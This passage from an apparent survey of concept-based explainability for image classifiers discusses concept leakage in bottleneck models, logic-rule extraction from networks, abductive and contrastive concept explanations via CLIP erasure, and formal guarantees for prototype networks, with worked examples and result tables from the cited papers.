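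Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding spare units for missing concepts did not solve the problem. In one test, the class depended on three independent concepts, but only two had labels. The true labels of those two allow a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect ranking, but a joint model with two units reached 0.999. A third, unlabelled unit did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the labelled units still carried information about other concepts.

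### Measuring and limiting leakage

An obvious remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should, on toy datasets whose concepts contained no information about the class.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage completely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats a model with yes-or-no concepts and independent training as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the images. Both views can be right, because one rounded answer carries at most one bit, but eight answers can divide the images into 256 groups. Rounding stops a single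 score from carrying extra information, but a long list of concepts may still identify a class through traits that have little to do with the class.

Parisini and colleagues propose two measures of leakage. The first, *concepts-task leakage* (CTL), is the extra information that a predicted concept gives about the class, compared with the concept's true label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

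Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score for concept i, cᵢ is its true label and y is the class. As before, I is mutual information and H is uncertainty. In the example with equal numbers of zebras and tigers, the true label gives 0 bits about the class, the score gives 1 bit, and H(y) is 1 bit, so the CTL is 1, its maximum. The second measure, *interconcept leakage*, compares how much information two concepts' predicted scores give about each other with how much their true labels give.

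These measures detect differences that accuracy misses. Two models of simple coloured shapes both predicted the concepts and the classes perfectly. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones did not harm the first model, but it made the second 67 percentage points less accurate than a head trained on true concepts. Both leakage measures were higher for the second model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is useful for flagging models at risk but can't precisely predict how much accuracy they will lose.

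Parisini and colleagues also identified what makes leakage worse:

- *A small λ* lets the model sacrifice the concepts for the sake of the class.
- *Missing concepts* raised leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model, even in some with a large λ.
- *Scores with too much room* can hold more hidden information. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities when the true concepts were simply present or absent.
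- *A head that is too simple* raised leakage in 7 of 9 kinds of model. If the class depends on the concepts in a nonlinear way and the head is linear, the encoder learns distorted scores that make up for the difference.

The last cause is a problem for anyone who wants rules, because linear heads are popular for being easy to read. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concept labels before building the model. If even a flexible head performs poorly, the vocabulary is incomplete for the task, and a larger λ will not generally prevent leakage.

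Some designs allow leakage in exchange for accuracy. A *concept embedding model* represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. On the bird photographs, such models kept essentially the same accuracy with up to 90% of the attributes removed, so their accuracy can't depend on having most of the named attributes. Parisini and colleagues explain it by class information in the vectors.

A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score, CTL, for one training run of each of four designs. The scores were 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts.

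Other measures have their own weaknesses. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds concepts in order, from the least to the most correlated with the class, and compares how well learned scores and true labels predict the class at each step. This requires true concept labels, as CTL does. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the extra information with a trained classifier, and finds that the stability of the estimate depends on the classifier used.

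### Bottlenecks without labelled training images

Two newer kinds of bottleneck don't require training images labelled with concepts. One, the *post-hoc* bottleneck, keeps a trained network's encoder and converts its activations into concept scores, for instance by measuring how far they lie along each CAV. It then trains a new head on those scores. This produces a new classifier, so its rules describe the original network only where the two agree.

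In a *label-free* bottleneck, a language model proposes concepts for each class, and CLIP or a similar model scores each image for them. Parisini and colleagues point out that these bottlenecks are sequential models with soft scores, so they can leak for the same reasons. They suggest measuring leakage on datasets that have concept labels. Some bottlenecks have an extra, unlabelled channel for information the concepts don't capture, but the head may then rely mostly on that channel.

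### Turning concept scores into a formula

Even without leakage, a bottleneck model with a hundred concepts does not provide a readable rule. *Logic explained networks* take concept scores as input and are designed so that a program can extract a short formula from them. In Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, the key component is a layer that makes the concepts compete for influence on each class:

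1. Add up the absolute values of the weights that leave concept j. Call this sum γⱼ.
2. Turn the sums into shares, αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(γₗ/τ), where the setting τ controls how strongly the largest sum dominates. Divide every share by the largest one, so that the strongest concept has a relevance of 1.
3. Multiply each concept's score by its relevance before using it. Weak concepts thus have even less effect.
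4. During training, add a penalty in proportion to the entropy −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. The entropy is highest when all concepts have equal shares and zero when one concept has everything, so the penalty favours a few strong concepts.
5. After training, keep the concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, round their scores to 0 or 1, and list these values with the network's answer for every picture. The list is a *truth table*.
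6. Join the concepts in each "yes" row with "and", putting "not" before those that are absent. Then join the rows with "or" and simplify.

Suppose a layer for "zebra" has a single unit with weights of 2 for striped (s), 1 for horse-shaped (h), −1 for orange (o) and 0 for grass. With τ = 2, the relevances are 1, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.37, so grass drops out of the formula. The network computes 2s + 0.61h − 0.61o and answers "zebra" when the result exceeds 1.5. For 200 pictures, the table might be:

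| Striped | Horse-shaped | Orange | Pictures | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 2.61 | zebra |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.00 | zebra |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 1.39 | other |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0.61 | other |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.00 | other |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 | other |

The second row could be close-ups of a zebra's flank, and the third could be tigers. The two "zebra" rows give

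(striped AND horse-shaped AND NOT orange) OR (striped AND NOT horse-shaped AND NOT orange)

which simplifies to "striped AND NOT orange". This formula agrees with the network on all 200 pictures.

But the network does not compute this formula. Two of the eight possible combinations never occur in the data, and one of them is a striped, orange, horse-shaped animal. The network would give it a score of 2.00 and classify it as a zebra, while the formula excludes it. A longer formula, "striped AND (horse-shaped OR NOT orange)", fits the same 200 pictures and matches the network on all eight combinations, but the table gives no reason to prefer it to the shorter one.

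### How accurate and how short are the formulas?

Barbiero and colleagues tested their method on two image tasks, telling odd digits from even ones and identifying the birds in CUB. They also tested it on two tasks without images, predicting which intensive-care patients survive and telling electoral democracies from other states.

| Task | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Ordinary network | Fidelity of the formulas |
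|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% |
| Democracies | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| Odd or even | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Birds | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% |

The first three columns give accuracy on new examples. The entropy-based network was about as accurate as an ordinary one and much better than a decision tree at identifying birds. Barbiero and colleagues report that their formulas, measured by number of terms, were far shorter than the rules of decision trees and of Bayesian rule lists, another method that produces readable rules, and almost as accurate. For odd digits, the method recovered the correct definition, which is that exactly one of "one", "three", "five", "seven" and "nine" is true.

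The fidelity figure for birds may be misleading. Each of the 200 species has its own formula. If the figure counts agreement separately for each species, a formula that never identifies its species would still agree with the network on about 99.5% of pictures.

The formulas for birds also varied between training runs. They scored 36% on a measure of how often the same concepts reappeared across five runs, while the formulas for digits scored 100%. Each run trained a new network on slightly different data, so each formula may accurately describe its own network, but none should be treated as the definition of a species.

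Since the formulas use rounded scores, low fidelity can also be a sign of leakage. In the example with one concept, no formula over "striped" can separate zebras from tigers, so any such formula's fidelity would be 50%. A faithful formula can expose a problem in the data. *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical rule "snow AND tree" for "wolf", which would suggest that the training pictures of wolves were all taken in snowy forests.

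### Learning rules from a finished network

Formulas of this kind can express that a picture contains a nose and a mouth, but not that the nose is above the mouth. *Inductive logic programming* can learn such relations. Like Concept Induction, it uses positive and negative examples and a list of facts about each. Here the positive examples are pictures that the network assigns to a class rather than pictures that activate a unit, so the rules describe the network's decisions.

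Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, applied this to three networks that tell normal faces from faces with their eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. All three were over 99% accurate. The method works as follows:

1. Train detectors for eyes, nose and mouth on the network's activations, in much the same way as Net2Vec.
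2. Take the centre of each detected region as the position of that part.
3. Record which parts lie above or to the left of others.
4. Choose 100 pictures, 50 from each predicted class, on which the network was least certain.
5. Pass these facts to Aleph, a program that learns logical rules.

For the VGG16 network, Aleph found the rule that a picture is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and another part, which can only be an eye, above the nose. This rule matched the network's decisions on 99.60% of 1,998 test pictures. The rules for the other two networks matched on 99.05% and 99.75%. The test pictures included the 100 used for learning, but leaving those out could lower the worst result only to about 99.0%.

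Rabold and colleagues chose the three concepts themselves and acknowledge that these may not match the features the network bases its decision on. Their detectors are probes, so they show only that the concepts can be decoded from the network's activations.

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoReX, which instead starts from filters that contribute to the class score. CoReX traces the score back through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a share of 3 and two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to its activation, they receive 2 and 1. By following one filter at a time, CoReX finds how much that filter mattered and which part of the picture it responded to. It treats the most relevant filters of the last convolutional layer as concepts, records their relative positions,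 and passes these facts to Aleph. A person can name a filter afterwards by looking at the pictures in which it mattered most.

For a network that separated teapots from vases, one rule was that a picture shows a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle. This rule covers only teapots that face right, so the full explanation needs several rules.

Finzel and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on the filters that appear in the rules. They first switched off the filters with little relevance, then also those in the rules, and measured the network's performance by its F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

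| Pictures | Fidelity of the rules | F1 without the less relevant filters | F1 without the rules' filters as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and jumbled faces, training set | 98.6% | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Normal and jumbled faces, test set | 99.8% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women and men, test set | 99.8% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots and vases | 99.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancerous and healthy tissue, test set | 99.8% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

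The jumbled faces give good evidence that the network depends on the filters in the rules, though a comparison that switched off equally many other relevant filters would make it stronger. For teapots, the rules matched the network's decisions almost perfectly, yet the network did just as well with all ten filters they mention switched off, so close agreement does not show that the network needs those filters. Other filters may carry the same information, in which case the ten may still contribute when they are active. Switching off a filter for spouts also tests only whether spouts matter, not whether their position to the right of the handle does.

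Finzel and colleagues also asked four bird experts to rank four kinds of explanation by usefulness: heat maps, rules in words, both together, and official descriptions of the species. The experts preferred the combination to heat maps or rules alone, and also ranked the official descriptions highly. Their agreement was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study did not test whether the experts could predict the network's answers.

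### Rules first, names afterwards

ERIC and NeSyFOLD also build rules from filters, but without spatial relations. Both treat a filter as "true" for an image if its activation map is strong enough overall and "false" otherwise, then learn rules that predict the network's answer from these values. ERIC, by Joe Townsend and colleagues, extracts the rules with a decision-tree method, and people name the filters by looking at the images that activate them. NeSyFOLD, by Parth Padalkar and colleagues, learns default rules with exceptions, such as "a bedroom if filter 12 is true, unless filter 40 is true". It names the filters automatically by comparing their active regions with labelled objects, much as Network Dissection does.

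In both methods, the names given to filters don't affect the fidelity of the rules. If filter 12 responds to both beds and sofas, a rule that uses it predicts the network's answers equally well whether the filter is called "bed", "sofa" or "filter 12". High fidelity is therefore not evidence that the names are right, and they need to be tested separately, as Dalal and colleagues did with new pictures. Rabold and colleagues' rules avoid this problem because each detector has a name from the start, but the rules may miss features that nobody trained a detector for.

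### What high fidelity leaves open

A rule can have high fidelity to a network simply because both are accurate. If the network classifies 99% of the pictures correctly and the rule classifies 99.5% correctly, they can disagree on at most 1.5%. Any correct description of a normal face would therefore have at least 98.5% fidelity to such a network, however the network reaches its answers. The experiments by Rabold and colleagues were close to this case, because their networks made almost no mistakes.

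Fidelity is more informative where the network is wrong. In CoReX's test on women and men, the network misclassified 57 of 400 faces, but the rules disagreed with it on only one. Rules that classified every face correctly would have agreed with the network on only about 86% of them, so the learned rules must reflect something about this particular network. However, Finzel and colleagues seem to have measured fidelity on the same pictures from which Aleph learned the rules, so some of the agreement may come from overfitting.

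Several different rules can also be equally faithful. In the same test, Finzel and colleagues found a rule that relied on an artefact at the border of one picture. When they excluded that concept, Aleph produced new rules that covered all the earlier examples except that picture. This improved the explanation but left the network unchanged, so if the network relied on the artefact before, it still does.

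An investigator can choose between rules that fit equally well by using pictures that the rules classify differently. The rule for VGG16 requires only one part above the nose, so a face with one eye painted over would still satisfy it. If the network rejected such faces, it would not be computing that rule, despite the 99.60% agreement. In the zebra example, a picture of an orange horse with stripes would distinguish the two formulas. Such pictures are rare in ordinary test sets, so the investigator has to make them.

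If a bottleneck model rounds each concept to 0 or 1, the investigator can also test the head directly, without images. Three concepts have eight combinations, and a rule that matches the head's answer on all eight describes the head exactly, though not how the encoder gets from pixels to concepts. The 112 bird attributes have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, which is too many to test, so proving that a few concepts are enough for a prediction requires reasoning about the head itself.

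## Which concepts are enough for a prediction?

Researchers in *formal explanation* prove statements of this kind. They first worked on classifiers whose inputs are separate features, such as the entries on a loan application, and looked for features that settle a decision whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation for a single decision:

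- An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. As long as these features keep their values, no change to the others can alter the result.
- A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can overturn the decision. With all other features fixed, some change to these leads to a different result.

"Minimal" means that no smaller subset would do the same job. One decision can have several minimal sets, and they can differ in size.

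### How the two kinds of set are related

Concepts can take the place of features. Suppose a photograph shows a harbour, water and a mast, and an investigator can erase any of the three from the network's activations. The network answers as follows:

| Concepts kept | Answer |
|---|---|
| harbour, water, mast | ship |
| harbour, water | ship |
| harbour, mast | ship |
| harbour | ship |
| water, mast | ship |
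| water | other |
| mast | other |
| none | other |

The answer is "ship" in all four rows that include "harbour", so {harbour} is an abductive explanation. {water, mast} is another, because the two concepts together guarantee "ship" and neither is enough alone. {harbour, water} also guarantees "ship", but it is not minimal. To change the answer, the investigator has to erase "harbour" and at least one of the other two concepts, so the contrastive explanations are {harbour, water} and {harbour, mast}.

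Each contrastive set overlaps with each abductive set, because otherwise some abductive set would remain intact and guarantee the old answer. A set that overlaps with every set in a collection is a *hitting set* of that collection. Ignatiev and colleagues built on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults to prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

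A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore compute those of the other kind. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), modern solvers can find one in practice, and this is often faster than searching for the smallest abductive explanation directly. The duality also identifies irrelevant features. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. If the photograph also showed a cloud that never affected the answer, "cloud" would not appear in any explanation of either kind.

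### Why pixels make poor features

Ignatiev and colleagues applied contrastive explanations to pictures of digits. They trained a classifier made of decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from fakes that a neural network had generated. For one real "6", changing a single pixel near the edge was enough to change the classifier's prediction. Some of the fakes had grey pixels along the edge, and the classifier had learned to use this defect to identify fakes.

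Abductive explanations are much harder to compute for pixels. Each picture had 784 pixels with 16 possible shades. To prove that 100 pixels are enough, a program has to show that the answer stays the same for all 16⁶⁸⁴ settings of the other 684. Solvers don't try these one by one, but Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that the problem is still generally NP-complete for neural networks. They also argue that pixels are the wrong level of description for people reading the explanation.

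### Erasing concepts through CLIP

Canizales and colleagues apply the same definitions to concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts in the vocabulary the investigator erases. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. Unlike TCAV, which measures how a small step towards one concept affects a score, this approach can find concepts that matter only in combination.

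The method takes its concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder:

1. For each concept, insert its name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a harbour", and average their CLIP text vectors.
2. Pass the image through the classifier's encoder to get the activations z.
3. Convert z to CLIP's space with a linear map, Wz + d. Its weights minimise the squared distance to CLIP's own vectors for a set of training images.
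4. Erase the chosen concepts from the converted vector.
5. Convert the result back with a second linear map, pass it to the head, and compare the prediction with the original.

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, so Canizales and colleagues first subtract the average vector of each kind. They then measure a concept's *strength* in an image as the cosine of the angle between the concept's vector and the image's vector. Strength can be negative, and erasing a concept sets its strength to zero. "Flight(−)" in an explanation means that the activations point away from "flight", which may help to rule out "plane".

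The maps lose information. Canizales and colleagues checked them with linear probes on the classifier's own activations. For one group of pictures, the "horns" probe gave these average scores:

| Classifier | Original activations | After conversion to CLIP and back | After erasing "horns" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The conversion alone removed more than half of VGG19's score. Both networks kept much of their remaining score after the erasure, so a concept that is absent from CLIP's space can still be partly present in the activations that reach the head. Canizales and colleagues suggest that VGG19 does worse because its 4,096 activations have to fit into CLIP's 512 dimensions.

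### Three ways to erase

Canizales and colleagues compare three erasure methods. Their own, *Ortho*, sets the dot product with each erased concept vector to zero, keeps the dot products with all the other concept vectors unchanged, and otherwise moves the activations as little as possible. The result is

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

Here z is the vector in CLIP's space, the columns of C are the concept vectors, and G = CᵀC. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which exists even when some concept vectors are combinations of others. The list t contains the desired dot products, with zeros for the erased concepts.

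Suppose "harbour" is the vector (1, 0), "water" is (0.6, 0.8), and the image is (1, 1). The image's dot products are 1 with "harbour" and 1.4 with "water". Deleting the part along "harbour" gives (0, 1), which also lowers the dot product with "water" to 0.8. Ortho gives (0, 1.75), which keeps the dot product with "water" at 1.4, but only by raising the second number well above its original value. Erasing one of several similar concepts can therefore produce unusual activations.

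*SPLiCE*, by Usha Bhalla and colleagues, first approximates the image vector as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights, for instance 0.7 × harbour + 0.5 × water + 0.3 × mast. Erasing "harbour" leaves 0.5 × water + 0.3 × mast. Because the sum is an approximation, replacing the image vector with it may change the prediction even when the investigator erases nothing.

The third method is LEACE, which hides a concept from every linear classifier. It needs a new calculation for each combination of concepts, which makes a long search slow.

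The methods also treat information outside the vocabulary differently. SPLiCE discards whatever its sum of concept vectors misses, while Ortho keeps anything unrelated to the concept vectors. So even if {harbour} is enough for a prediction under Ortho, that prediction may also depend on features that the vocabulary does not name.

### The monotonicity assumption

With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, proving that ten of them are enough would require testing all 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is *monotonic*, meaning that if the network gives its original answer with some concepts erased, restoring any of them never changes that answer. One test is then sufficient, because if the network keeps its answer with all 290 other concepts erased, it also keeps it with only some of them erased.

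The ship example satisfies the assumption, but a slightly different example does not. Suppose the photograph also shows a road, and the network predicts "truck" whenever "road" is kept and "water" is erased. With all four concepts present, it still predicts "ship". The set {harbour} passes the single test, because that test erases the road along with everything else. But if the investigator keeps the harbour and the road and erases the water and the mast, the network predicts "truck", so {harbour} does not guarantee "ship".

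To see how often this happens, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 most widely shared explanations for each of several groups of pictures. They added up to ten random concepts to each abductive set, one at a time, and repeated the test. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the group. They conclude that the assumption holds for the great majority of combinations near the tested one. The results support this for VGG19 on satellite images (99%), but not for rivers that ResNet18 mistook for annual crops (53%).

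They also prove that monotonicity does not affect which contrastive sets are minimal, but the proof assumes a check of every smaller subset. Two of their three search algorithms remove only one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, these algorithms can stop too early and miss a smaller contrastive set that they could reach only by removing two concepts at once.

### Three search algorithms

*NaiveEnum* tests single concepts, then pairs, then larger sets, and skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found. 300 concepts form 45,150 sets of one or two, and the number grows quickly as the sets get larger.

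*XpEnum*, adapted from Ignatiev and colleagues, uses the duality to search for both kinds of explanation at once. In the original ship example, it could proceed like this:

1. Keep nothing. The answer changes, so erasing all three concepts is enough to overturn it. Restoring "water" makes no difference, but restoring "harbour" or "mast" as well brings back "ship". The first contrastive explanation is {harbour, mast}.
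2. Keep a minimal hitting set of what it has found so far, such as {harbour}. The answer is "ship", so this is an abductive explanation.
3. Try another hitting set that does not contain {harbour}, namely {mast}. The answer changes, and shrinking the erased set {harbour, water} is impossible. This is the second contrastive explanation.
4. Keep {water, mast}, which overlaps with both contrastive sets. The answer is "ship", so this is the second abductive explanation. No other candidates remain, and the search ends.

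*XpSatEnum* looks for explanations that many pictures share. It collects the explanations from an earlier search and tests each one on all the other pictures in the group. If an explanation works but is not minimal, the algorithm shrinks it.

### The experiments and their limits

Canizales and colleagues studied five classifiers on two datasets. RIVAL10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects, and EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten kinds of land.

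| Classifier | Dataset | Concepts in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without further training | both | 150 |
| ResNet18 | RIVAL10 | 300 |
| ResNet18 | EuroSAT | 300 |
| VGG19 | RIVAL10 | 200 |
| VGG19 | EuroSAT | 200 |

They grouped pictures by how the network classified them, such as cars it classified correctly or lakes it misclassified as pasture. Each group had at most 700 pictures, and groups of errors usually had fewer than 100.

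Canizales and colleagues left out every picture whose prediction stayed the same after they erased the whole vocabulary, because no set of listed concepts could explain it. They kept a picture only if its prediction changed under every erasure method in use. With SPLiCE, this often left no pictures for the two VGG19 classifiers, so they dropped SPLiCE for both. The results therefore describe only the pictures that the vocabulary can explain.

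The searches were also limited to sets of at most two concepts for NaiveEnum, 250 rounds for XpEnum, and ten hours for every run. LEACE produced almost no abductive explanations within these limits, because XpEnum was too slow with it and sets of two concepts were too small to preserve a prediction.

Even so, the searches found many explanations for each picture. These are the averages with Ortho, with abductive explanations before the slash and contrastive ones after it:

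| Pictures | XpEnum | XpSatEnum | NaiveEnum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, ResNet18 | 43 / 8 | 548 / 1,602 | 216 / 4 |
| Misclassified trucks, ResNet18 | 29 / 7 | 88 / 46 | 614 / 401 |
| Cats, VGG19 | 63 / 7 | 714 / 337 | 167 / 48 |
| Lakes mistaken for pasture, VGG19 | 195 / 52 | 10,234 / 665 | 4 / 465 |

The large differences between algorithms show that no single search came close to finding every explanation. A person who sees one explanation for a picture is therefore seeing one of hundreds or thousands.

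### Explanations that many pictures share

Ten thousand explanations are too many to read, so Canizales and colleagues looked for a few that apply to a whole group. They randomly split each group in half and compared the most frequent explanations in each half, up to the top five. The two lists usually overlapped substantially, for both correct predictions and errors.

They also counted how many explanations they needed to cover every picture in a group. The best erasure method needed five or fewer for each of the four groups in the table, and the next best usually needed no more than ten. Coverage fell when they mixed pictures from different groups, which suggests that the common explanations are specific to a behaviour.

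Explanations with one or two concepts each covered more pictures than longer ones, and Canizales and colleagues infer that searching for long explanations is unnecessary. But this pattern follows partly from the definition, which counts only minimal sets. If {harbour} is enough for the prediction on a picture, {harbour, water} does not count as an explanation for that picture. NaiveEnum's limit of two concepts also favoured short sets.

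The most widely shared explanation depended heavily on the erasure method. For cars that ResNet18 recognised, the contrastive explanations with the highest coverage were:

| Erasure | Concepts to erase | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | drive(+), flight(−), animal(−), wild(−), hunter(−), farm(−) | 19% |
| SPLiCE | civic(+) | 47% |
| LEACE | wheel(+), barrier(−) | 89% |

"Civic" probably refers to the car model. Ortho may need more concepts because it preserves the scores of related ones, such as "taxi", while LEACE also removes what correlates with the erased concept. If so, we can't say which concepts the network needs until we decide how erasing one concept should affect related ones.

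High coverage also doesn't show that a concept's name is right. For satellite images of annual crops, the abductive explanation with the highest coverage in VGG19 was "modest", which was enough on its own for 96% of the images, and "memorial" was enough for 90%. Neither concept is obviously useful for recognizing crops. Their directions probably overlap with something useful that is missing from the vocabulary, and errors in the map to CLIP may also contribute.

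### What the guarantee covers

For each abductive explanation, the method directly shows only that the head still gives the original answer after all the other listed concepts are erased in CLIP's space and the result is converted back. The stronger claim, that the answer stays the same under every combination of these erasures, depends on monotonicity. For a contrastive explanation, the method shows that erasing the set changes the answer.

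Whether a set of concepts is enough for a prediction, and whether it is minimal, can change with the picture, the vocabulary, the erasure method or the pair of maps. A claim that a set is minimal also requires that the search checked the smaller subsets or, if it removed concepts one at a time, that monotonicity holds.

The guarantee does not extend to editing the photograph. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove the concepts in contrastive explanations, such as the sea and the freight around a ship, from the pictures. The networks still gave the original answer for 96% of the edited pictures. The removed concepts still had positive strengths in the activations, and Canizales and colleagues suggest that the encoder infers them from context.

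Alternatively, the vector for "sea" may partly represent ships. A ship on a white background would still score positively for "sea", and erasing "sea" would weaken the evidence for a ship. Ortho does not prevent this because it protects only concepts in the vocabulary, from which Canizales and colleagues had removed words too similar to the class names. Either way, a contrastive explanation such as {sea, freight} describes the effect of removing two directions from the activations and does not show how the classifier would respond to an image of the ship out of the water.

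### Proofs for prototype networks

Soria and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee for a different kind of classifier. A *prototype network* compares regions of an image with prototypes taken from training images and computes the class scores from the similarities. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, explains a decision by showing the few most similar prototypes.

Their example shows why this can mislead. A network tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

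| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Both images score 115 for royal, but the first scores 47 for emperor and the second scores 137. "Royal beak" has the highest similarity in both, so ProtoPNet would give the same one-prototype explanation for opposite predictions.

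An *abductive latent explanation* adds prototypes until the answer is certain. For the first image, it is enough to add the second-highest similarity, 3 for the emperor neck patch. The other three similarities can then be at most 3. Even in the worst case for "royal", where the emperor beak and the back and belly both reach 3 and the royal crest is 0, royal scores 95 and emperor 81. The guarantee therefore depends on a prototype that counts against the answer, because its low similarity limits the others.

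Soria and colleagues call this the top-k method. They also developed two methods that use distances between prototypes. The first applies the triangle inequality. If an image region is at distance 1 from "royal beak", and "royal beak" is at distance 5 from "emperor beak", the region must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from "emperor beak". The second encloses the region in ever smaller spheres. Neither needs an external solver.

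They prove that any image that satisfies the resulting limits gets the same class. This covers all possible images, while the method of Canizales and colleagues covers only edited versions of one image. The price is size. With the triangle inequality, an explanation is a list of pairs, each consisting of an image region and a prototype:

| Dataset | Prototypes needed with top-k, correct answers | Pairs needed with the triangle inequality, correct answers | Pairs needed, wrong answers |
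|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 9 | 6 | none tested |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 37 | 7 | 19 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Oxford Pet | 68 | 749 | 18,130 |
| CUB (birds) | 217 | 671 | 98,000 |

Soria and colleagues regard these explanation sizes as a finding about prototype networks, which researchers have often called interpretable by design. Except on MNIST, the ten most similar prototypes were usually not enough to guarantee the prediction. When the network misclassified bird or pet photographs, the explanation had to include every possible pair, so a very long explanation may mean the network is unsure.

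Some of the explanations' length may come from the method. Its limits on each similarity are looser than they need to be, so removing a pair can make the proof fail even when no real image would get a different prediction. The explanations are minimal for this proof method, but a more precise one might find shorter explanations. The prototypes also have no names unless a person supplies them.

### Exact tests for a linear head

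Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, extend such proofs to networks without prototypes. They treat each unit before a linear head as a concept and limit its activation to between 0 and 1. For a predicted class c and a rival class k, the smallest possible lead of c when only the units in S keep their values is

Γₖ(S) = δₖ + Σ (q in S) z_q Δ_q + Σ (q not in S) min(0, Δ_q)

Here z_q is the activation of unit q, Δ_q is its weight for c minus its weight for k, and δₖ is the difference between the two classes' constants. The last term sets each free unit to the value that most lowers c's score relative to k's. If Γₖ(S) is positive for every rival k, fixing the units in S guarantees the prediction c. Removing units from S one at a time, until no other unit can be removed without losing the guarantee, gives a minimal set without assuming monotonicity.

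In a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds, the minimal sets contained 354 to 434 of the 512 units on average, depending on the order in which units were removed. Hoarau and colleagues turn each set into a heat map instead of naming its units, so readers cannot learn from the proof what the units represent.

A similar calculation could strengthen the explanations of Canizales and colleagues. With Ortho, the edit that erases several concepts is the sum of the edits that erase each one. If the map back from CLIP and the head are also linear, and nothing rescales the vectors in between, each erasure changes the lead over a rival class by a fixed amount. An investigator could then compute the worst combination directly by erasing all the concepts outside the set that each reduce the lead when erased, and no others. This would replace the monotonicity assumption with a proof, but only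 for the chosen vocabulary and maps.

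## Where does the concept vocabulary come from, and when is it unsuitable?

Apart from prototypes and unnamed filters, the explanations so far use concepts that somebody chose in advance. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, distinguish methods that get their concepts from people, through annotations or descriptions, from methods that discover concepts without labels. The table covers the methods that get them from people:

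| Method | What the investigator must supply | Who chooses the concepts | Can it report a missing concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, compositional explanations | images with a mask for each concept | the makers of the dataset | partly: a unit may match nothing |
| Probes, TCAV | example pictures with and without the concept | the investigator | no |
| Concept bottleneck models | concept labels for the training images | the designer, before training | partly: even a head trained on true labels does poorly |
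| Concept Induction | an ontology and images with annotated objects | the ontology's authors and the annotators | partly: a label may fail on new pictures |
| CLIP-Dissect | a word list, a vision-language model and unlabelled images | whoever compiles the list | no: it always returns a word |
| Erasure through CLIP | a word list, a vision-language model and images for fitting the maps | whoever compiles the list | partly: a prediction may survive the erasure of every concept |

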